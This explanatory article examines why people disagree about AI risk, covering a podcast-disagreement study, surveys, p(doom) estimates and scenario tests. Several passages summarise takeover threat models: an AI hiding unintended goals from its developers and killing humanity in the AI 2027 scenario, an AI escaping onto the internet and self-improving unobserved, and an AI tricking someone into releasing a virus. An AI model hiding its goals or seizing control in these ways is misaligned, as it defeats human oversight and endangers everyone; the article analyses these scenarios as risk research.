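Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio disagree about AI and jobs, though both expect machines to take over work that people do now, and Dalio accepts that automation is good on average. The models found four root disagreements between them, two of which are about cause and effect. Altman expects AI to make society much richer and to create new jobs, while Dalio expects the gains to widen inequality unless governments step in.

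The models labelled the other two roots evaluative. In one, Altman thinks moving people into better jobs is desirable, while Dalio thinks polarisation and unequal education are serious harms. These judgements are compatible, since one person could hold both. The last root is a more convincing disagreement about values. Dalio thinks a change that harms many people calls for an emergency response even if it benefits the average person, and Altman sees no cause for concern. They could agree on all the employment statistics and still disagree about what society owes the people who are harmed.

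The researchers compared the views of Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman on companionship. Kuyda says that 80% of conversations with Replika make users feel better straight away, and that people feel less lonely when they talk to a virtual friend. Huberman thinks human company is preferable and that replacing it with AI in dating would be bad, but he does not dispute her figures. The models found three disagreements between the two speakers and labelled all three evaluative.

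A larger study of Replika's users would not change Huberman's mind if he thinks comfort from a machine is worth less than comfort from a person. But Huberman was talking about AI personas on dating platforms, while Kuyda was talking about loneliness. One person could consistently want chatbots for isolated people and no fake profiles on dating apps, so the two may not disagree by the researchers' own test.

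### What people disagreed about most

The table compares root disagreements with premises in general. On extinction, for example, 28.6% of the premises in the paired arguments were causal, but causal disputes made up 40.1% of the root disagreements.

| Type | Extinction: premises | Extinction: roots | Jobs: premises | Jobs: roots | Companionship: premises | Companionship: roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
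| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% | 24.0% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% | 34.2% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 4.1% | 10.4% |

On extinction, people disagreed about causal claims and forecasts more often than expected from the number of such premises, and about facts and values less often. About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over causal claims or forecasts, and only one in nine was over a value judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the sceptics and concerned participants also disagreed mainly about the long-term future.

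Truong and colleagues grouped the speakers' causal arguments by topic. Many concerned whether engineers can control an AI's motives. Five optimists argued that the desire to dominate comes from natural selection, which AI never went through. Twelve pessimists argued that a very capable AI with the wrong goals would push humanity aside, often citing instrumental convergence. Other arguments concerned how quickly AI could become powerful enough to do this.

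In the companionship debate, value disagreements made up 29.6% of the roots and 33.4% of all disagreements, including derivative ones. Neither figure is significantly higher than the 25.7% of premises that were evaluative. The 255 pairs come from only 34 optimistic and 25 pessimistic conclusions, each of which appears in many pairs, so one unusual speaker can affect dozens of results. When the researchers allowed for this, the 95% interval for the difference in roots was −9 to 17 percentage points. After the same adjustment, the interval for the excess of causal disputes about extinction stayed above zero, at 6 to 17 points.

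Speakers also left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated. A podcast listener would therefore hear only a little over half of the value judgements that the models identified, and the figures for values depend heavily on what the models inferred.

### How far to trust the results

Several weaknesses in the study could affect its figures. Fridman chooses the guests on his podcast, and in an earlier version of the study, about 88% of the speakers who discussed AI risk were men. The guests in a pair were usually not answering each other. For example, Dalio recorded his episode in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and Altman recorded his in 2023. Podcast guests also have a reason to avoid sounding heartless, so they may present a disagreement about values as one about facts.

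A bigger problem is that the models may have mislabeled the conflicts. When both worker models found the same conflict about extinction, they agreed on its type 84.6% of the time, but they could share a bias. In earlier research by Koçak and colleagues, language models diagnosed short descriptions of conflicts nearly as well as people did, but attributed too many of them to causal beliefs. Unless the newer models have improved, the study probably overstates the share of conflicts about causal beliefs, its largest category.

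Some labels look wrong. The models called Yampolskiy's premise that existential risks allow no second chance "factual", and it appears in two of the three roots in his dispute with LeCun. If "existential" means that nobody can recover, the premise is true by definition. If Yampolskiy means that the first serious failure of a superintelligence will be that bad, he is making a forecast. On either reading, the premise doesn't describe anything that has happened. The models also labeled as "factual" the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that AI designed for intimacy works as a psychological and social weapon of mass destruction, but Harari is condemning the technology as well as describing it.

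The comparison with premises is also debatable because it assumes that, if no type were especially controversial, each type's share of disagreements would match its share of premises. But speakers mention many facts that nobody would dispute, such as that engineers improved jet engines over decades. These facts add to the count of factual premises, which makes factual disputes look surprisingly rare. If the researchers had expected each of the five types to supply a fifth of the roots, the 19.0% for facts would have been close to what they expected.

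Even so, values are probably not the main source of disagreement about extinction on this podcast. Evaluative disputes make up 11% of the roots, and to match causal disputes they would have to rise to more than a quarter, with the whole increase coming from roots now classed as causal. Scattered mistakes would not cause a shift that large, but the models could have missed value judgements throughout, as they seem to have done with LeCun and Yampolskiy.

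### Why some Americans rejected the 2023 statement

Podcast guests mostly have a professional interest in their subject. Soon after the Center for AI Safety published its statement in 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed it to 1,101 ordinary Americans from an online panel and asked whether they agreed with it and why. Two researchers then sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed. One explanation could contain several reasons.

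| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason, that other problems take priority, may reflect a value judgement or a forecast. Someone who puts climate change first might care more about the people it harms, or might think it is much more likely than AI to do serious damage. About a fifth of those who mentioned other priorities also made the empirical claim that AI was not a threat yet. Younger people mentioned other priorities more often than older people (43.3% compared with 27.8%), and the researchers suggest that this may reflect concern about climate change and similar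 causes.

The "not yet" answers also leave out a premise. AI's current inability to kill everyone is a reason to do nothing only if that inability will last a long time, or if people will have time to respond once it ends. Most LeCun-style optimists would defend one of those premises. The survey can't show whether respondents had either in mind, or whether the reasons they wrote down were the ones that had persuaded them.

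The two studies measured different things, so they can't support the conclusion that lay people disagree about values while experts disagree about causes. Rethink Priorities asked about a statement that calls AI risk a priority and compares it with pandemics and nuclear war, which invited people to talk about priorities. Fridman asked open questions. The survey's researchers recorded only what people wrote, whereas the models in the podcast study added premises that the speakers had left out. The survey also covered only people who disagreed with the statement. Its percentages are shares of those people, while the podcast study's are shares of conflicts between two speakers.

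A fair comparison would ask lay people and experts the same question and code their answers the same way. The question should leave out priorities, for example by asking only whether AI could cause human extinction and why. Until somebody does this, nobody knows whether values explain more of the disagreement about AI risk among lay people than among experts. Even the survey gives only limited support to the idea that they do, since most of the reasons in the table are empirical.

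### How much evidence is enough?

Sorting claims this way assumes that people can settle the facts first and bring in their values afterwards. Some philosophers think scientists need values earlier. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. He said this decision depends on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake".

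A false positive means accepting a false claim, and a false negative means failing to accept a true one. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Values in Science*, gives the example of a new drug. If a disease is deadly and has no treatment, doctors may reasonably accept weaker evidence that the drug works than they would for a mild disease that they can already treat. The same evidence could be enough in the first case but not in the second, because the consequences of being wrong are different.

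Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that this risk also affects how scientists describe their data. Her main example is dioxin, a pollutant that researchers fed to rats for two years. Toxicologists later looked at slides of the rats' livers and disagreed about which changes were cancerous. Calling a doubtful change cancerous risked exaggerating the danger of dioxin, while calling it harmless risked missing a danger to the public.

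People who test AI face similar choices. Suppose an evaluator reads 100 records of a model's behaviour and finds four clear cases of deception and eleven doubtful ones. She could report a deception rate of 4% or 15%. If she thinks missing a dangerous model would be worse than a false alarm, she has a reason to count the doubtful cases. A newspaper reader who sees only the percentage would take it for a fact.

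### Who has to prove their case?

Inductive risk helps explain why people in the AI debate argue about the burden of proof. On Fridman's podcast, the investor Marc Andreessen said that arguments for extinction risk lack testable predictions, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He wanted people who fear AI to prove that it is dangerous. Yampolskiy instead asks for proof of safety when he objects that nobody can guarantee it permanently. Each man sets a standard that the other side can't currently meet, so the side that doesn't bear the burden of proof wins by default.

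Some of this is a question of probability, not values. If a claim seems very unlikely, it takes strong evidence to make it likely. Suppose Andreessen starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI will destroy humanity, and then learns something that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. His estimate should rise to about 2%. Someone who started at 10% should rise to 69% on the same evidence. Their estimates differ because they disagreed at the start about how extraordinary the claim was, which is largely a matter of worldview.

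People who agree on the probability of harm from AI can still disagree about whether it is high enough to call AI "dangerous" or low enough to call it "safe". Those who mainly fear losing new medicines or giving governments too much power will want a lot of evidence of danger, while those who mainly fear extinction will want a lot of evidence of safety. Disputes over the burden of proof are therefore partly about values, even when both sides talk only about evidence.

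The podcast study has trouble classifying such disputes. The models compared Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described how an AI could find security flaws, reach the internet and improve itself unobserved. They found two root disagreements, a factual one about whether the arguments for extinction are testable and a causal one about whether those arguments contradict themselves. They classified Andreessen's rule about extraordinary proof as evaluative, but didn't match it with anything Yudkowsky had said, so it isn't part of any of the four disagreements they found. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their five types don't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what justifies a belief. In a handful of cases, a model had invented its own label for the second kind, and the researchers reclassified those disagreements as evaluative. Others may remain under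 "factual" or "causal", so the 11.1% for values is probably too low.

### What separation can still do

In 1956, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known reply to Rudner. He said that scientists can state how probable each hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. An evaluator could follow his advice by reporting four clear cases and eleven doubtful ones, and letting readers choose how cautious to be.

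Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who states a probability must still decide that it has enough support to be worth stating. Douglas thinks that reporting probabilities reduces the problem but does not remove it. For example, someone had to decide that the eleven cases were doubtful and that the other 85 were not. Another philosopher, Isaac Levi, thought scientists should judge evidence by shared standards, such as how simple a theory is and how much it explains, and ignore the social consequences of a mistake. Dressel notes that this ideal of value-free science has since lost much of its support among specialists.

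Even if Rudner is right, values aren't evidence. Douglas considers it legitimate for values to help decide whether the evidence for a claim is sufficient, but treating them as a reason to believe the claim is wishful thinking. Someone who says that AI must be controllable because the world needs the cures it could bring has made that mistake, and so has someone who believes in a coming catastrophe because the AI companies deserve to be stopped. *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal* (2022) argues that the argument from inductive risk may not refute the value-free ideal, because it still keeps values out of the evidence.

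Douglas also suggests how an outsider can tell the two roles of values apart. If people's values only affect how much evidence they want, new evidence that reduces the uncertainty should eventually change what they say. If no evidence ever does, they either care about only one kind of mistake or are using their values as evidence, and she thinks others should stop relying on them in either case. A non-specialist can apply this to Andreessen by asking what test result would make him worry, and to Yampolskiy by asking what result would reassure him. Yampolskiy's standard of a permanent guarantee is hard for any result to meet, and so is Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof until he says what would count.

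Separating the claims also shows which questions non-specialists need experts to answer. They can't check for themselves whether a system that modifies its own code could escape every safeguard, so they depend on people like LeCun and Yampolskiy for that. But training in computer science gives neither man special authority on how much assurance the public should demand before someone builds a superintelligence.

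## What a stated probability of catastrophe means

Many people who worry about AI already follow Richard Jeffrey's advice and state a probability. They call it their p(doom), their own estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. It used to be mostly a topic for insiders, but by September 2026 it had become "a gut-level question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

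A listener learns very little from a stated probability alone, because two people who both answer 10% may expect quite different futures. To compare their answers, the listener needs to know which event each person has in mind, by what date, under what conditions, and how each arrived at the number.

### Which doom, by when, and if what?

Nate Soares uses "extinction" to mean "literally everyone on the planet dying", he told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that surveys AI researchers, also counts futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

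"Catastrophe" can also mean something much less severe than human extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The study's examples of such an outcome are a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" refers to human extinction, so the two figures are not comparable.

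A forecast's deadline matters because the probability of catastrophe can only grow as the deadline moves later. A 10% chance of extinction by 2036 is therefore a more alarming forecast than a 10% chance by 2100.

A forecast's conditions are easily lost when people repeat it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Anyone who leaves out the condition of rapid progress is reporting a gloomier forecast than the experts made.

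### Zero per cent and five per cent

Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker, comments on AI under the name @8teAPi. He is not Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology". When Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, asked for his p(doom), Prakash answered "probably 0%", then "maybe 5% on the high end". In his introduction to the episode, Shapira gives Prakash's considered answer as "literally zero" by 2050, and says Prakash sees a 5% chance that every human body will have been discarded for a silicon substrate by then.

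These two figures are consistent if losing our bodies doesn't count as doom, for example because people's minds would carry on in machines. But someone who thinks a copy of a mind is not the person would describe the same future as everyone dying, and would put Prakash's p(doom) at 5% or more. The gap between zero and 5% comes from a philosophical question about what it takes for a person to survive, not from how fast AI will improve. On speed, Prakash sounds much like the people he disagrees with, since he expects AI to start improving itself within a year.

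Prakash's figure of zero is a separate problem, because no evidence could raise it. People update on new evidence by multiplying their odds by the strength of that evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Someone who really held a probability of zero could watch AI systems seize one country after another without becoming any more worried. Prakash argues that no single system can take over because many AIs will compete and somebody has to pay for every data centre. Those are reasons to think a takeover unlikely, but anyone who admits that they could be mistaken should give a figure above zero. He may only have meant that the chance is too small to bother with. He also claims that "all economists agree with me", although the title of another *Doom Debates* episode gives the economist Noah Smith's p(doom) as 0.1%.

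### Tracing the public figures

Hubinger's figure is the easiest to trace, because he posted it himself. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". This is a minimum, so his actual estimate could be 11% or 40%. GDN Online reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" and did not spell out how later ones might kill everyone.

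Other researchers gave higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two, from Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the interviews in which Irving compared humanity's chances to a coin toss and Neel Nanda gave a figure he called absurdly high.

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Deadline | Conditions | Basis |
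|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | None stated | Personal judgement |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | None reported | None reported | Personal judgement |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | None reported | None reported | Personal judgement |
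| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, reported second-hand | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | Personal judgement |
| Prakash Narayanan, commentator | 0% | "Doom", apparently not counting a move to silicon | 2050 | None stated | Argument from competition and cost |

Williams's 70% covers only futures in which nobody intervenes, so it is less alarming than it looks next to Hubinger's 10%. A reader who accepts the 70%, thinks a slowdown is as likely as not, and puts the risk after a slowdown at 10% would have an overall estimate of 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. A reader who thought a slowdown almost certain would end up close to 10% while still accepting Williams's 70%.

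The same reasoning applies to low figures. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that some optimistic forecasters presumably expect governments to restrict AI. If so, their low numbers are not a reason to leave it unrestricted.

Within days, other writers had changed the deadline in Hubinger's forecast. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says "this decade", but the article itself says "within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger correctly, then restates his claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". Both errors may come from confusing him with Jacob Coxon, whose post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), said the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon gave no probability,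 so combining his date with Hubinger's number produces a forecast that neither man made.

### One year's share of the risk

Readers can compare figures with different deadlines by converting them to a yearly risk. If the risk r is the same every year and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving ten years, then

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.9, so r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

The annual probability is slightly more than 1% because later years count only if humanity has survived the earlier ones. Reaching the same 10% by the end of 2030 would require about 2.4% a year, so Shendruk's slip changes the claim considerably.

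The conversion misleads if the risk changes from year to year, as Hubinger evidently expects. He rates today's models as a low risk but worries about what they may become. A risk of 0.1% in each of the first five years and 2% in each of the next five also adds up to about 10% over the decade, but it leaves people five fairly safe years to act.

Extending the constant rate is worse. At 1.05% a year, the chance of extinction by the end of 2100 would be about 54%, a figure Hubinger did not give. He could consistently think that the danger will be mostly over if humanity gets through the first years of superintelligence. Anyone who was unsure whether the danger was real should also lower their estimate after humanity survives for a while, but the formula keeps the risk the same every year.

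### Five answers and two averages

People who state a p(doom) in public are self-selected, so their estimates are a poor guide to what their profession thinks. AI Impacts instead asks thousands of researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general form of the question has no deadline or conditions.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the general question in the 2023 wave received 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says the headlines were all variations on researchers thinking there was a 5% chance. Headlines that used the mean instead would have given a figure about three times as high.

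Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total divided by five, 81 / 5 = 16.2%. If the most worried researcher said 15% instead of 65%, the mean would fall to 6.2% and the median would stay at 5%. A few very high answers can therefore raise the mean a lot, while the median doesn't depend on how far above it the higher answers are. Although none of the five believes the probability is 16.2%, the mean has one natural interpretation, as the probability for someone who is about to pick one of the five at random and adopt that person's opinion.

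Neither average shows how much the real answers differed. Even without the highest and lowest 5%, they ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

AI Impacts published a newer wave in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, the median answer to the general question was now 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania adds that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. Because the answers date from 2024, they can't reflect the attack on Hugging Face or anything else that alarmed people in the summer.

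The median doubled from 5% to 10% between the two waves, but this does not show that researchers became twice as worried. The mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. Across the three wordings of the question in the newer wave, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If 49% had done so, the median of those answers would have been lower, perhaps 5% again.

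### Who answers, and to which question

AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses for the newer wave and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580. Nobody knows what the other 90% think. Researchers may have been more likely to reply if they were worried about AI, or if they found the subject silly and wanted to say so. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that such surveys also attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and that optimism could make them either more hopeful about AI or more afraid of it.

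The sample probably also has too few people from the leading labs, because AI Impacts finds researchers through their publications and those labs now publish less. If Samuel Marks is right that senior developers are the most concerned, including more of them would raise the figures. It would also give more weight to people whose independence Newport questions.

The wording of a question can lead to inconsistent estimates. In the survey's 2022 wave, the median probability was 10% for extinction or disempowerment because humans fail to control AI, but 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general (Grace, 2022). Losing control is one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than the total. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, called the result weird. Perhaps naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

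The median answer also varied with the question's wording in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 10% for one version and 5% for the others, including versions with a 100-year limit. Adding the limit left the median unchanged, although it should have lowered the probability. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal version of the 2023 survey that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

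*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a far larger gap, with a mean of 50.5% when the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered an adapted version of the question. The paper suggests that the answers may have differed because people who attend such an event are not typical, they chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years. The organisers had also added a condition about AI development continuing "unimpeded". Because all of these things changed at once, nobody can say how much of the 34-point gap came from the condition.

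A non-specialist confused by all this may ask a chatbot. Julian Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10.0%, with nine-tenths of the answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is misleading, because human experts disagree much more. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written, as well as choices developers made in training. A chatbot's answer of 10% is therefore not independent support for Hubinger's 10%.

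### A degree of belief

An insurer that says a house has a 0.3% chance of catching fire this year is reporting a measured frequency. It has counted about 30 fires per 10,000 similar houses in an ordinary year, and can check next year whether the rate has changed. A stated probability of AI catastrophe, or p(doom), cannot be a measured frequency, because nobody can count how many civilisations built superintelligence and were destroyed by it.

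A stated probability of catastrophe is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person believes something. If Hubinger believes there is a 10% chance of extinction within the decade, he should find it exactly as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. Economists often use bets to measure beliefs, but a bet wouldn't work here because nobody could collect the winnings if extinction happened.

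Subjective probabilities are still open to criticism. They must be consistent with each other, so a person who gives 10% for extinction by 2036 can't give 5% for extinction by 2050. And if a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a hundred different events, about ten of them should happen. A forecaster who passes that test is well calibrated, which is some reason to trust their next 10% estimate. But passing it on elections and product launches is only weak evidence of skill at judging something that has never happened. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts itself warns that even experts' accuracy on such questions is uncertain.

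### Do numbers give guesses false authority?

Amanda Shendruk, a data journalist, objects that Hubinger's 10% "sounds scientific" and makes a wild claim seem authoritative, as if he knew something others don't. She is right that the number sounds scientific. Many percentages in the news come from counting something, so readers may assume this one does too. Hubinger did write "I personally think", but the Reuters story in The Straits Times left those words out and reported him as saying there was a more than 10% chance. A reader who learns that the number is a personal judgement should treat it as testimony and ask what his reasons are.

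Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, so that people can "prove or disprove them". A 10% forecast of catastrophe does badly by that standard, because humanity's survival would not refute it. Claims without a number, such as "AI could kill everyone" or "AI almost certainly won't", are even harder to refute. To meet Khlaaf's standard, a speaker has to describe a mechanism with steps that researchers can test, whether or not they also give a percentage.

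The best reply to Shendruk is that words hide disagreement. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the "very near term". Someone who thinks the chance is 1% and someone who thinks it is 60% could both agree with him, and they would not find out that they disagree until one of them gave a number.

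In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to write that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". When Sherman Kent of the CIA then asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The shared phrase had hidden their disagreement about the forecast. The Politico poll has the same weakness, because the 26% of Americans who saw a "moderate" risk that AI destroys humanity may have meant anything from one in a thousand to one in three.

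Defining phrases such as "very unlikely" doesn't fully prevent misunderstanding. The United Nations' climate panel uses "very likely" for chances above 90% and "very unlikely" for chances below 10%. In a 2009 experiment by the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues, readers of the panel's sentences took such phrases to mean chances closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they had the definitions. Putting the numbers in the sentences helped. If readers treat warnings about AI the same way, a scientist who calls extinction "very unlikely" may worry them more than one who says "less than 1%".

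Hubinger's number is better than an adjective, provided that people know it is a judgement. A range with reasons would be better still. "Somewhere between 5% and 40%, mostly because we have no plan for aligning superintelligence" would have given the public more information than "more than 10%", even though it sounds less scientific.

Someone who answers in whole percentages also can't express a risk between zero and 1%, and people who think extinction extremely unlikely may write 1% because it looks small. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to answer in odds and showed them examples of rare events for comparison, their typical estimate of extinction risk fell from a few per cent to less than one in a million. Another of Hanania's commenters argues, plausibly, that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policies. The same is hard to argue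 for 2% and one in a million, but changing only the format can apparently move a lay person's answer that far.

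## Testing worst-case and best-case scenarios

Scenarios describe a sequence of future events, so they can show how a catastrophe would happen, which a number such as Hubinger's 10% leaves out. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain and has two endings. In the worse one, AI systems take control and kill humanity in 2030. "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay that Dario Amodei published in October 2024, describes a best case in which AI helps defeat most diseases within about a decade.

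Readers who like either the worst-case or the best-case scenario tend to look for flaws only in the other. Applying the same tests to both is fairer.

### Possible, plausible and probable

A scenario is possible if nothing we know rules it out. It is plausible if someone can describe a way it could happen in which each step fits what we know about people and machines, and probable if it is more likely than not to happen. For *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Axios reporters privately asked AI leaders which risk worried them most, and almost all named a pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop. The article calls this scenario plausible but not likely.

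People can also disagree about whether a scenario is plausible. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that he can easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Nate Soares suggested that an AI might not need a human accomplice if it could use an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared the task to building a Lego model without instructions, because the pieces don't assemble themselves. His objection doesn't rule out the scenario, but it shows that Larsen and Soares need to explain how the virus would be assembled.

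An improbable scenario can still deserve attention. A house fire is improbable too, and people buy insurance.

### Why detail persuades

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was 31, outspoken and bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They asked students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy. For any two events A and B,

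P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), which is never more than P(A)

Some critics think that the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. That can't explain the result of another experiment, in which professional forecasters each judged a single event. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, although relations could also have broken down without an invasion.

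A detailed AI scenario can mislead in the same way. If a scenario has eight steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, it has only a 17% chance of happening as told, even though no single step looks doubtful. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, acknowledges in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true. But he says that working out a future in detail is valuable even if that future is unlikely.

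Detail can also be a good reason to change one's mind. A reader who thought an AI takeover was unlikely because they couldn't see how it could happen may learn of a way from *AI 2027*. They should then raise their estimate of the probability of a takeover in general, but give the specific story a lower probability than a takeover of any kind.

### The same tests for both stories

A non-specialist can list a scenario's steps and find the one the outcome depends on most. They can then ask what people should see at that step, and by when, if the scenario is right, and compare that with what has happened.

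| Test | *AI 2027*, takeover ending | "Machines of Loving Grace" |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | AI automates coding and then AI research; superintelligence follows within a year; it hides goals that nobody intended; its developers continue for fear of China; people give it factories and weapons; it kills them | AI arrives that is smarter than Nobel prizewinners in most fields; millions of copies do research and stay under control; discoveries in biology come about ten times faster; trials and regulators keep up; the benefits reach most people |
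| Step carrying the most weight | The AI's hidden goals survive attempts to find and correct them | Faster discovery quickly produces treatments that patients can get |
| What people should see | Automated coding in early 2027 and superintelligence around the end of that year | Very powerful AI, perhaps as early as 2026, then 50 to 100 years of medical progress in 5 to 10 years |
| Record by autumn 2026 | Progress slower than in the story; the hidden goals untested | Too early to judge the medical claims |

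A reader can find the most important step in a scenario by removing each step in turn and checking how much of the ending still follows. *AI 2027* makes this easier by including a second ending, in which OpenBrain's AI also becomes superintelligent, but its developers find its hidden goals in time and humanity survives. In the scenario, humanity's survival therefore depends more on whether people can detect and correct an AI's goals than on how fast AI improves.

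The weak point in Amodei's essay is the years that new drugs spend in trials. Narayanan and Kapoor count this delay among the limits that better AI can't remove. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and that better drugs could be shown to work sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" describes a middle case in which the delays persist.

The worst-case and best-case scenarios begin in much the same way, with AI soon outperforming human experts. News of a more capable model is therefore some evidence for both, but it doesn't help readers judge which outcome is more likely.

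### How the authors scored *AI 2027*

Early in 2026, AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each numerical prediction for pace, with 100% meaning that progress was on schedule and 50% that it was half as fast as predicted. The overall score was roughly 65%.

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
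|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | By June | By October |
| Lead over the closest American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. They thought most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

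Later in the year, the AI Futures Project raised the score. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's and uses 75% as a working figure. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because the update left out some older predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where progress had been slow. The method of averaging matters just as much. In the first grading, averaging the individual predictions would already have given 75%, but the project preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

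The scenario's writers graded it themselves. They published their calculations and admitted several misses, which counts in their favour, but they also chose which predictions to include and how to combine them. Outsiders have questioned the results. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the writers explained that a very low score for how much AI speeds up AI research was mainly due to the team changing its estimate of the starting level.

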